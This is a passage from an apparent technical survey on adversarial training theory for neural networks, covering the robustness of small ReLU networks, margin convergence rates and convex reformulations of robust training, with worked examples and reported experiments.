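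The dimension $d$ must be much larger than both $n\|\mu\|^2$ and $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Under this condition the training set is separable even though the distribution is not. With constants set to 1, MNIST, which has 784 pixels per image, would allow at most 28 training images. Wang and colleagues have in mind settings such as medical imaging and DNA data, where there are few patients and many measurements.

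The proof shows that training behaves almost linearly here, so a linear calculation illustrates the result. Let $\|\mu\| = 10$, $n = 100$ and $d = 100{,}000$, with standard Gaussian noise and few wrong labels. The sum $w = \sum_i y_i x_i$ is roughly $n\mu$ plus the noise vectors of all the examples. On a mislabelled training example, the signal contributes $-n\|\mu\|^2 = -10{,}000$ to the margin, but the example's own noise vector contributes about $d = 100{,}000$. The classifier therefore fits the wrong label with a large margin.

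As in the earlier example of a linear model that fits noise, memorisation hardly affects clean predictions but makes attacks more effective. On a new input, the margin for the true label has mean 10,000 and standard deviation $\|w\| \approx 3{,}300$, so the error is about 0.1%. A Euclidean attack of radius $\nu$ lowers the margin by $\nu\|w\|$, so a radius of 1 raises the error to about 2% and a radius of 3 raises it to about 50%. The classifier withstands attacks up to a radius of roughly $\|\mu\|^2\sqrt{n/d} \approx 3.2$.

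The theorem gives a threshold of the same form. With high probability, adversarial training reaches zero robust error on the training set, including the mislabelled examples, and drives the robust training loss below any positive target. For attack radii up to $\tfrac1C\|\mu\|^2\sqrt{n/d}$, the robust error on new data is at most

$$\rho + 2\exp\Big(-c\Big(\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{C}\sqrt{\frac nd} - \nu\Big)^2\Big),$$

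where $C$ is a large constant and $c$ depends on the noise distribution. The clean error obeys the same bound with $\nu = 0$, even if training used attacks as large as $\|\mu\|$. Because $d$ must exceed $Cn\|\mu\|^2$, the robust guarantee covers only attacks much smaller than $\|\mu\|$. For attacks of radius $\|\mu\|$ or more, Wang and colleagues show that every classifier has a robust error of at least one half, since the adversary can move the two cluster centres onto each other.

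The proof again measures progress along a fixed direction, now $\mu/\|\mu\|$ instead of $v$. Mislabelled examples reduce this progress, and they could outweigh the other examples if their losses stayed much larger. The central lemma rules this out by showing that $|\ell'|$ for any two training examples stays within a constant factor of each other throughout training.

The proofs treat smooth and non-smooth activations differently. A smooth activation must have a positive slope everywhere and a Lipschitz derivative, and $z\sigma'(z)$ must stay close to $\sigma(z)$. Leaky ReLU with a rounded kink meets these conditions, which let the proof use a Taylor expansion to bound how much each step changes the margins. Non-smooth activations must be exactly homogeneous, but they need a positive slope only for positive arguments, so ReLU qualifies.

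The ReLU proof relies on a count of active units where Mianjy and Arora use the slope $\alpha$ on the negative side. After the first step, for each training example, a constant fraction of the units have output weights that match its label and stay active under every allowed perturbation. The proof requires a width of at least order $\log n$ and a stronger signal, with $\|\mu\|^2$ at least of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ up to logarithms. Reaching a robust training loss of $\tau$ then takes on the order of $1/(\eta\|\mu\|^2\tau^2)$ steps, which does not involve $\alpha$.

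The theorem assumes an exact attack, which no efficient algorithm computes for ReLU networks in general. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used 20-step PGD to train a network with 1,000 ReLU units on 100 synthetic examples, 10% of them wrongly labelled. The training loss under attack went to zero, while the test error under attack approached 10%, the rate of wrong labels. The theorem covers small attacks on a specific kind of data, so robust overfitting on real images does not contradict these results.

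### Removing dense mixtures from the hidden weights

In both settings so far, a linear classifier can be both accurate and robust. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, construct data on which linear classifiers are accurate but fragile, while a ReLU network can be robust. An input is $x = Mz + \xi$, where the columns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are orthonormal and $\xi$ is noise. The hidden vector $z$ is sparse, with about $k$ nonzero entries, each at least $1/\sqrt k$ in absolute value. The label is the sign of $\langle w^*, z\rangle$, where all entries of $w^*$ have similar size.

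The natural linear classifier, $\langle Mw^*, x\rangle$, has an output of order 1 and weights of length about $\sqrt d$, so an attack of length about $1/\sqrt d$ changes its prediction. A robust network ignores small coefficients:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^d w_i^*\big[\sigma(\langle M_i, x\rangle - b) - \sigma(-\langle M_i, x\rangle - b)\big], \qquad b \approx \frac{1}{2\sqrt k}.$$

An attack along $Mw^*$ spreads its length over all $d$ coefficients and leaves most of them below the threshold $b$, where the units are inactive. The zero slope of ReLU protects this network's prediction against attacks of any length well below $1/\sqrt k$. For $d = 10^6$ and $k = 145$, the linear classifier fails at a radius of about 0.001, while $1/\sqrt k$ is 0.083.

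Allen-Zhu and Li train pairs of units of this form. They add Gaussian noise to each unit's argument, which on average gives a smoothed ReLU. They do this to make the gradient smooth, so that it is easier to analyse how many training examples are needed. They also fix the output weights and raise the thresholds $b$ on a set schedule.

Ordinary training then reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy but nearly zero robust accuracy at a radius slightly below $1/\sqrt k$, even with unlimited data. Robust accuracy is low because many hidden units learn a single direction $M_j$, as they should, but also pick up small multiples of many other directions. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a dense mixture. It arises because each gradient step adds a little of the average correlation between input and label to the weights.

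If the mixture is $s\sum_j w_j^* M_j$ with a tiny coefficient $s$, its inner product with a clean input is only of order $s$, because $z$ is sparse. In the example with $d = 10^6$, an attack of length 0.083 along the mixture changes this inner product by about $83s$. The attack direction depends on the data, not on the trained network, so the same perturbation works against independently trained networks.

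Adversarial training removes the dense mixtures and leaves most of each weight vector unchanged. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that training with a one-step gradient attack makes the network robust against every perturbation of the same radius. This result is stronger than the lazy-training theorems, which bound only the loss under the attack used in training. The proof starts adversarial training from a network that has finished ordinary training, so that the two sets of weights can be compared. In practice, adversarial training usually starts from random weights, and experiments in the paper suggest that the starting point makes little difference.

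In the same paper, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and predictors from the network's own neural tangent kernel cannot achieve meaningful robust accuracy at this radius, so training must leave the lazy regime to produce a robust network for these data. They also found that, in image networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-34, adversarial training after ordinary training changed most hidden weight vectors only slightly.

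### Strong and weak features

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, use inputs made of patches, as in a convolutional network. A few patches contain a strong feature of the correct class, such as the ears of a cat, and the many others contain a weak one, such as a texture. The attack, measured in the maximum norm, is large enough to replace a weak feature with that of another class, but too small to erase a strong one. A network can fit the clean data with either kind of feature, but it is robust only if it relies on the strong ones.

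The activation is a smoothed ReLU, which is zero for negative arguments, proportional to $z^3$ up to a small threshold, and linear after that. Li and Li choose it because plain ReLU is not smooth at zero. The choice also affects the result, because the slope starts at zero and grows like $z^2$, so the network learns a feature faster if it has already learned it a little.

In their simulation, one patch has a feature of strength 2 and fifteen patches have features of strength 1. Near the start of ordinary training, let $A$ and $B$ be the weights on the strong and weak features. They grow at rates proportional to

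$$2^3A^2 = 8A^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 15\cdot 1^3\,B^2 = 15B^2.$$

If both start at the same small value, $B$ grows without limit in finite time under these equations, while $A$ grows only by a factor of $15/7 \approx 2.1$. In actual training, $B$ grows until it fits the labels, and then the gradients become small and $A$ stays small. Li and Li prove that ordinary training ends this way, with almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

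Adversarial training starts in the same way. Its attack takes one gradient step, clipped to the radius $\nu$, and this step is tiny while the network has learned little. Once the weak features become influential, the attack erases them and they stop growing. In the simulation, $\nu = 1.2$, so the attack can reduce the strong feature only from 2 to 0.8. The feature's growth rate depends on the cube of the remaining fraction, so it never falls below $0.4^3 = 6.4\%$ of its normal value. The strong feature therefore keeps growing and eventually dominates. Robust test accuracy in the simulation stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then began to rise.

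Li and Li prove that the trained network correctly classifies every allowed perturbation of every training example and almost all perturbed new examples. Their theorem covers two-layer networks and one-step attacks, and they leave deep networks and PGD to future work.

The two feature-learning analyses disagree about what adversarial training does. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that it cleans the features ordinary training has found, without learning new robust features or removing existing ones. Li and Li argue that it suppresses one set of features and strengthens another. These conclusions depend largely on the data models. In the sparse model, each direction $M_j$ is safe to use and only their mixture is fragile, whereas the patch model contains fragile features by design. Both papers support their account with experiments on real images, so adversarial training may well do some of each in practice.

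### Homogeneous networks and their limiting direction

Other work assumes almost nothing about the data and studies the solution that training approaches. It relies on the network being positively homogeneous, meaning that scaling all the weights by $c > 0$ multiplies the output by $c^h$ for some fixed degree $h$. The predicted class then depends only on the direction of the weights.

For ordinary training, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, state the main theorem, which combines results of Lyu and Li with later work by Ji and Telgarsky. Suppose that gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss of a two-layer ReLU network reaches a loss low enough to classify all training examples correctly. The weights then grow without limit, and their direction converges to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

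$$\min_W \tfrac12\|W\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_W(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i.$$

At a KKT point, $W$ is a non-negative combination of the vectors $y_i\nabla_W f_W(x_i)$, and only examples with margin exactly 1 contribute. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of result to steepest descent in other norms, also with infinitely small steps.

The KKT conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that in many cases the limit is not even a local optimum. A large margin relative to the size of the weights also differs from a large distance between the inputs and the decision boundary. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite two 2023 papers that describe settings where the networks at the KKT points have poor robustness.

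Lv and Zhu (2022) take up the adversarial case in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Homogeneity carries over to it easily. Define the worst margin of example $i$ as

$$q_i(W) = \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} y_i f_W(x').$$

Scaling the weights by $c$ multiplies the margin at every $x'$ by $c^h$, so it multiplies $q_i$ by $c^h$ and leaves the worst input unchanged. The natural counterpart of the problem above has the constraints $q_i(W) \ge 1$. For a linear model under Euclidean attacks, these become $y_i\langle w, x_i\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\| \ge 1$, which agrees with the limit Li, Fang and colleagues found. Any $W$ that meets the constraints, optimal or not, classifies every perturbed training example correctly.

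Euler's identity also holds at a perturbed input, whatever value the software assigns to the ReLU's derivative at zero, because a unit whose pre-activation is zero contributes nothing to the output or to the inner product of the weights with the gradient. The growth of the weights is therefore as easy to control as in ordinary training.

The difficulty is in showing how fast the loss falls. The argument for ordinary training uses the chain rule, which can fail for the robust loss when the worst input of a ReLU network lies on a kink, as in the earlier one-weight example. This problem does not arise if the attack is exact and the network is continuously differentiable in its weights.

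Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation conflicts with homogeneity. If $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$ for all $c > 0$, then $\sigma$ has a constant slope on each side of zero. It is differentiable at zero only if the two slopes are equal, which makes it linear. A smooth homogeneous network therefore needs an activation of higher degree, such as the squared ReLU $\max(0, z)^2$, whose slope rises continuously from zero. Recent work on ordinary training, such as *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026), assumes both smoothness and homogeneity. Wang and colleagues instead relax homogeneity, using a smoothed leaky ReLU that deviates from it by only a bounded amount.

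All of these theorems assume that training has reached a point where the network classifies the training set correctly. In the adversarial version, the network would have to classify all perturbed training examples correctly. The theorems do not show that training reaches that point.

### How slowly the margin improves

Gradient flow has no step count, so these limits give no information about running time. Smorodinsky and colleagues measure the speed in a case small enough to solve. They study ordinary training, with no attack at any stage, and ask how quickly it moves the decision boundary away from the data. The network is

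$$f(x) = \sigma(w_1x + b_1) - \sigma(w_2x + b_2),$$

and the data are the points $-1$ and $1$ with labels $-1$ and $+1$. The most robust boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both points. Gradient descent on the exponential loss, with a fixed step size of at most 0.5, converges to this boundary from almost every start with a loss below 0.5. But after $t$ steps, the distance still falls short of 1 by an amount of order $1/\ln t$.

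After a while, each unit is active on only one of the two points. The first unit's weight and bias then always grow by equal amounts, and so do $-w_2$ and $b_2$. The boundary lies at

$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights. The denominator grows only like $\ln t$ because the gradients shrink as the examples become easier.

With initial values $w_1 = 3$, $w_2 = -1$ and zero biases, the boundary is already perfect. But the point $-1$ has the higher loss, so training raises $b_2$ faster than $b_1$ and pushes the boundary towards $1$. Later $x^*$ is about $1/(\ln(\eta t) + 2)$. With a step size of 0.5, the distance from the boundary to the nearest point changes roughly as follows.

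| Steps | Distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.86 |
| 6,000 | 0.90 |
| 130 million | 0.95 |
| $7 \times 10^{42}$ | 0.99 |

Smorodinsky and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with a standard random initialisation, and 2,368 of them reached a small loss. In about 10% of these, the numerator settled at 1 or more, so these runs are at least as slow as the one in the table. The researchers argue, but do not prove, that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since the same dynamics can occur in part of the network. A robustness of 0.9 may be good enough in practice, and reaching it here takes only thousands of steps.

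For linear models, adversarial training can reach a large margin much faster than ordinary training. Enlarging the steps as the loss falls also improves the rate in linear models, from $1/\ln t$ to $1/t$. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in a ReLU network, such large steps can overshoot and switch units off permanently.

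## Rewriting training as a convex problem over activation patterns

The proofs so far follow gradient descent on the network's weights. Another approach replaces the training problem with a convex problem that has the same optimum. It works because a finite training set allows only finitely many activation patterns. Here, a pattern lists one unit's gates on all training inputs, instead of all units' gates on one input.

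### Counting the patterns

The hyperplanes $\langle w, x_k\rangle = 0$ of the training inputs $x_k$ cut the space of a unit's weights $w$ into cones, and all weights in one cone give the unit the same gates on the training set. (Appending a constant 1 to every input takes care of the bias.) Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, use a classical bound on the number of patterns $P$:

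$$P \le 2\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{j} \le 2r\Big(\frac{e(n-1)}{r}\Big)^r.$$

Here $r$ is the rank of the data, the dimension of the space that the $n$ training inputs span.

For the points $-1$, $0$ and $1$ with a bias, the rank is 2 and the first bound gives 6 of the 8 conceivable patterns. The argument $wx+b$ changes sign at most once along the line, so no unit can be active at only the middle point or at only the two outer points.

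| Examples $n$ | Rank $r$ | Patterns, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 100 | 10 | $4 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 1,000 | 10 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 600 | 147 | $3 \times 10^{143}$ |

For a data matrix of fixed rank $r$, the number of activation patterns grows polynomially with the number of examples $n$. It grows exponentially with the rank until it reaches $2^n$ at $r = n$.

### A convex program with the same optimum

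Pilanci and Ergen train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network, with a penalty on the squared weights:

$$\min_{w_r,\,a_r}\ \sum_{k=1}^n \ell(f_W(x_k), y_k) + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{r=1}^m\big(\|w_r\|^2 + a_r^2\big).$$

Their convex program has two weight vectors for each pattern $i$, $v_i$ for units with positive output weights and $v_i'$ for units with negative ones. If $g_{ik}$ is the gate of pattern $i$ on example $k$, the program is

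$$\min_{v_i,\,v_i'}\ \sum_{k=1}^n \ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^P g_{ik}\langle v_i - v_i', x_k\rangle,\ y_k\Big) + \beta\sum_{i=1}^P\big(\|v_i\| + \|v_i'\|\big)$$

subject to $(2g_{ik}-1)\langle v_i, x_k\rangle \ge 0$ for all $i$ and $k$, and the same for $v_i'$. The constraints keep each vector in the cone of its pattern, so that a ReLU unit with these weights really has the gates $g_{ik}$. The outputs are linear in the variables, which makes the problem convex.

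Pilanci and Ergen prove through convex duality that the two problems have the same optimal value if the network is wide enough. The equality can also be proved directly. Multiplying $w_r$ by a positive number and dividing $a_r$ by it leaves the network's function unchanged, and the penalty is smallest when $\|w_r\| = |a_r|$, where it equals $\beta|a_r|\|w_r\|$. Setting $v = |a_r|w_r$ therefore turns each unit into a vector in the cone for its activation pattern without increasing the penalty. Units with the same pattern and output sign can be added, because their sum stays in the cone and its norm is at most the sum of their norms. Conversely, each nonzero $v_i$ becomes a unit with hidden weights $v_i/\sqrt{\|v_i\|}$ and output weight $\sqrt{\|v_i\|}$, and each nonzero $v_i'$ becomes one with a negative output weight. The network needs one unit per nonzero vector, and some optimal solution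 has at most $n+1$ nonzero vectors.

Two data points are enough to work through the program by hand. Let the inputs be $1$ and $-1$, both with target 1, and let the loss be half the squared error, with $\beta = 0.1$ and no biases. There are two patterns. Units with positive weights are active only at $1$, and units with negative weights only at $-1$. The program splits into two identical problems, the first of which is

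$$\min_{v \ge 0}\ \tfrac12(v-1)^2 + 0.1v.$$

Its solution is $v = 0.9$, with value 0.095. The variables $v_i'$ are zero because a negative output would increase the error. The optimal network is $0.9|x|$, with two units and a total objective of 0.19.

The width matters because a single unit can fit only one of the points and reaches an objective of 0.595 at best. Two units are enough to reach the optimum, but gradient descent may not find it. If both start with small positive hidden and output weights, small steps keep the hidden weights positive, so neither unit ever becomes active at $-1$ and the objective stays at or above 0.595.

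A convex solver reaches 0.19 from any starting point. This guarantee does not require random initialisation, separable data, or the assumption that the weights stay near their starting values. However, it does not apply to gradient descent on the original weights. Pilanci and Ergen note that the global optima are among the stationary points of the original problem, but gradient descent can stop at stationary points that are not optimal. They ran stochastic gradient descent from ten random starts on five points on a line. With 8 units it got stuck at local minima, and more runs reached the optimum with 15 and 50 units.

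### Patterns that hold under attack

An attack can change the gates that the program treats as fixed. A perturbed input might then have a low loss in the convex program but a high loss in the network. Bai, Gautam and colleagues, in *Practical Convex Formulations of One-hidden-layer Neural Network Adversarial Training* (2022), prevent this by requiring every pattern to hold on the whole perturbation set. For maximum-norm attacks of radius $\varepsilon$, the constraints become

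$$(2g_{ik}-1)\langle v_i, x_k\rangle \ \ge\ \varepsilon\|v_i\|_1,$$

and likewise for $v_i'$. This is the condition, familiar from the search for worst inputs, under which no perturbation can switch a unit. Geometrically, each unit's kink must keep a distance of at least $\varepsilon$ from every training input.

In the example with the points $-1$, $0$ and $1$, a unit with argument $wx+b$ has its kink at $-b/w$. The adversary cannot change the constant input that carries the bias, so the constraint is $|wx_k+b| \ge \varepsilon|w|$. For $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a kink between the points must lie between $-0.7$ and $-0.3$ or between $0.3$ and $0.7$. For $\varepsilon > 0.5$, no kink can lie between the points, so the network is linear across all three perturbation sets.

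Because no gate can flip, the network is linear on each perturbation set. Its input gradient there is

$$\theta_k = \sum_{i} g_{ik}(v_i - v_i'),$$

and the dual-norm formula for linear models gives the worst margin, $y_k\langle\theta_k, x_k\rangle - \varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1$. With the hinge loss, the robust program therefore minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n \max\big\{0,\ 1 - y_k\langle\theta_k, x_k\rangle + \varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1\big\} + \beta\sum_i\big(\|v_i\|+\|v_i'\|\big)$$

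subject to the stricter constraints. A linear model has one vector $\theta$ for all examples, while here examples with different gates have different vectors. Bai and colleagues also treat the squared loss, where the largest absolute error is $|\langle\theta_k,x_k\rangle - y_k| + \varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1$. In *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (2022), Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi add the cross-entropy loss.

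Bai and colleagues account for the attack by enlarging the list to include every activation pattern that some perturbed training set can produce. This is unnecessary because any nonzero $v_i$ that satisfies the constraints already has pattern $i$ on the clean inputs. The additional patterns can therefore only have zero weights.

### Why the robust program gives only an upper bound

The convex program solves the inner maximisation exactly for every network it allows, although this maximisation is NP-hard for ReLU networks in general. But the program excludes networks that have a kink inside a perturbation set, and one of these may achieve a lower objective value. The program's optimal value is therefore an upper bound on that of the robust training problem. The two values are equal if some optimal robust network has no kink inside any perturbation set.

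Two examples show that the gap can be large. Let the inputs be $0.5$ and $3$, both labelled $+1$, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and no biases. Every kink then lies at zero, inside the first interval, $[-0.5, 1.5]$. The constraints force all weights to be zero, so both examples have hinge loss 1. The network $\tfrac12\sigma(x)$ also has a worst-case loss of 1 on the first example, but its smallest output on the second interval, $[2, 4]$, is 1, so the loss there is zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best robust objective is 0.55, while the convex program gives 1. (Allowing biases would remove this particular gap, since the kink could then move out of the interval.)

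Ordinary adversarial training does not have the convex program's constraints, so the network's kinks can move through the perturbation sets at any time. Solving the convex program exactly therefore does not show whether PGD training converges, or to what solution.

### Sampling the patterns

With a standard interior-point solver and the squared loss, solving the original program takes at most on the order of $d^3r^3(n/r)^{3r}$ operations. For 1,000 examples with 10 features, this bound is $10^{66}$. Pilanci and Ergen point out that the exponential dependence on the dimension cannot be avoided unless P = NP, even for networks with two hidden units. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) lists exact reformulations for convolutional networks, transformers and deeper networks, but notes that exact training algorithms are often intractable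 in practice even for two-layer networks.

Pilanci and Ergen suggest drawing random weight vectors and using only the patterns they produce. The smaller program is still convex, but its optimum may be higher. Bai and colleagues prove a guarantee for $P_s$ sampled patterns. If

$$P_s \ge \frac{n+1}{\psi\xi} - 1,$$

then with probability at least $1-\xi$ over the sample, one more random pattern lowers the optimal value with probability at most $\psi$. The required number is linear in $n$ and does not depend on the rank. For 600 examples and $\psi = \xi = 0.1$, it is about 60,000. A sharper condition in the longer paper by Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi reduces this to about 12,000.

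The theorem does not directly bound the distance to the exact optimum, as the longer paper acknowledges. A rare pattern may still lower the loss considerably. Some sampled patterns are also useless under attack. In the three-point example with $\varepsilon > 0.5$, the pattern that is active only at $1$ allows only zero weights.

To test the sampling, Bai and colleagues trained on 40 random points in the plane, without an attack. Sampling more than 128 patterns hardly improved the loss. They compare this number with an upper bound of 11,239, but Pilanci and Ergen's first bound is much lower, at 80 patterns without biases and 1,562 with them. The test therefore sampled a large share of the possible patterns, so it is weak evidence for problems where sampling omits almost all of them.

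### Experiments with the robust program

In their main experiment, Bai and colleagues separate two classes of CIFAR10 using 600 images, each reduced to 147 numbers. The attack radius is 10, presumably on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. They sampled 36 patterns out of as many as $3 \times 10^{143}$, far fewer than their theorem requires, and compared the resulting networks with gradient-trained networks of 72 units. The table gives averages over seven runs, and its last column shows the value of the objective that each method minimises.

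| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gradient descent | 79.6% | 45.6% | 0.315 |
| Ordinary, convex | 81.0% | 0.4% | 0.007 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 76.6% | 62.4% | 0.822 |
| Adversarial, convex | 78.4% | 66.8% | 0.651 |

The convex method reached a lower robust objective than PGD training, even though it solves a more restricted problem. PGD can only underestimate the worst-case loss, so the true objective of the PGD-trained networks is at least 0.822. Gradient-based training therefore missed the optimum by a clear margin. However, reaching a global optimum of the ordinary training problem does not guarantee robustness, since the network in the second row solved that problem almost perfectly and had hardly any robustness.

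The restriction can also leave the convex program with a worse objective than PGD training reaches. Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods in an earlier version of the work, *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, using 581 medical records with five features and an attack radius of 0.12 after standardisation. PGD training reached an objective of 0.70, compared with 0.97 for the convex program. A likely reason is that few hyperplanes in five dimensions can pass between 581 perturbation boxes without touching one, though the sampling of 120 patterns may also contribute. The convex method still had slightly higher accuracy under PGD attack, at 75.7% against 74.0%, and trained in 38 seconds instead of 143.

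For larger problems, Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi split the ordinary convex program into small subproblems with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). They tested it on 11,809 MNIST images of the digits 2 and 8, with squared loss and 24 sampled patterns. An interior-point solver reduced the training loss to 1.1 in about four hours, but the network classified only 71.0% of test images correctly. Ten ADMM iterations took 13 minutes and gave a loss of 223 and a test accuracy of 98.9%. Gradient descent reached the same accuracy in 74 seconds with a loss of 422. The network with the lowest training loss was by far the least accurate, so the value of a global optimum depends on how well the objective represents the actual goal.

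### Polynomial activations

Replacing ReLU with a polynomial removes the activation patterns. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) uses the activation $0.09z^2 + 0.5z + 0.47$, a least-squares approximation of ReLU. The polynomial is close to ReLU only for moderate values of $z$. At $z = -10$, for example, it equals 4.47, whereas ReLU equals 0.

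With this activation, the network's output is a quadratic function of the input. Its coefficients depend on the weights only through the sums $\sum_r a_r w_r w_r^\top$, $\sum_r a_r w_r$ and $\sum_r a_r$. In earlier work, Bartan and Pilanci replaced these sums with two positive semidefinite matrices of size $d+1$, which makes ordinary training convex. Their result assumes hidden weight vectors of length 1 and a penalty on the absolute values of the output weights.

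For Euclidean attacks, the worst case of a quadratic function also has an exact convex description. The margin is at least $t$ for all perturbations $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ if some $\lambda \ge 0$ satisfies

$$y f(x+\delta) - t \ \ge\ \lambda\big(\varepsilon^2 - \|\delta\|^2\big) \quad\text{for every } \delta,$$

since the right-hand side is non-negative inside the ball. A classical theorem, the S-procedure, adds that such a $\lambda$ always exists if the margin is at least $t$ in the ball. For example, let the margin be $1-\delta^2$ with a single input and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Its minimum is 0.75, and with $t = 0.75$ and $\lambda = 1$ both sides equal $0.25 - \delta^2$. The condition requires a certain matrix to be positive semidefinite, and this matrix is linear in the network's coefficients, $t$ and $\lambda$.

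Kuelbs and colleagues prove that, for this activation, the resulting program has the same optimal value as the robust training problem if the network has enough units, and $2(d+1)$ are always enough. By contrast, the robust ReLU program gives only an upper bound.

In tests on breast-cancer data with a one-step attack in the maximum norm, the robust network classified 76.4% of test examples correctly at radius 0.9, while the ordinary convex network classified 15.0% correctly. Both reached 99.3% on clean data. When the training radius exceeded about 2.3, balls around examples of different classes overlapped so much that the robust network predicted only the majority class.

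Kuelbs and colleagues also retrained the last two layers of a deep network on CIFAR10. In the ReLU version, they sampled 500 patterns, replaced the constraints with penalties and used the gradient method Adam. At radius $8/255$, accuracy under attack rose from 17.0% for the standard network to 40.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.0%. The global guarantee does not cover this experiment because the penalties allow constraint violations. In addition, the program limits perturbations of the features entering the last two layers, while the attack changes the pixels. The attack may also have been weak, since strong attacks of this size usually reduce a standard network's accuracy to almost zero. With only 1% of the training images, the polynomial network reached 30.8% and the ReLU network 16.8%.
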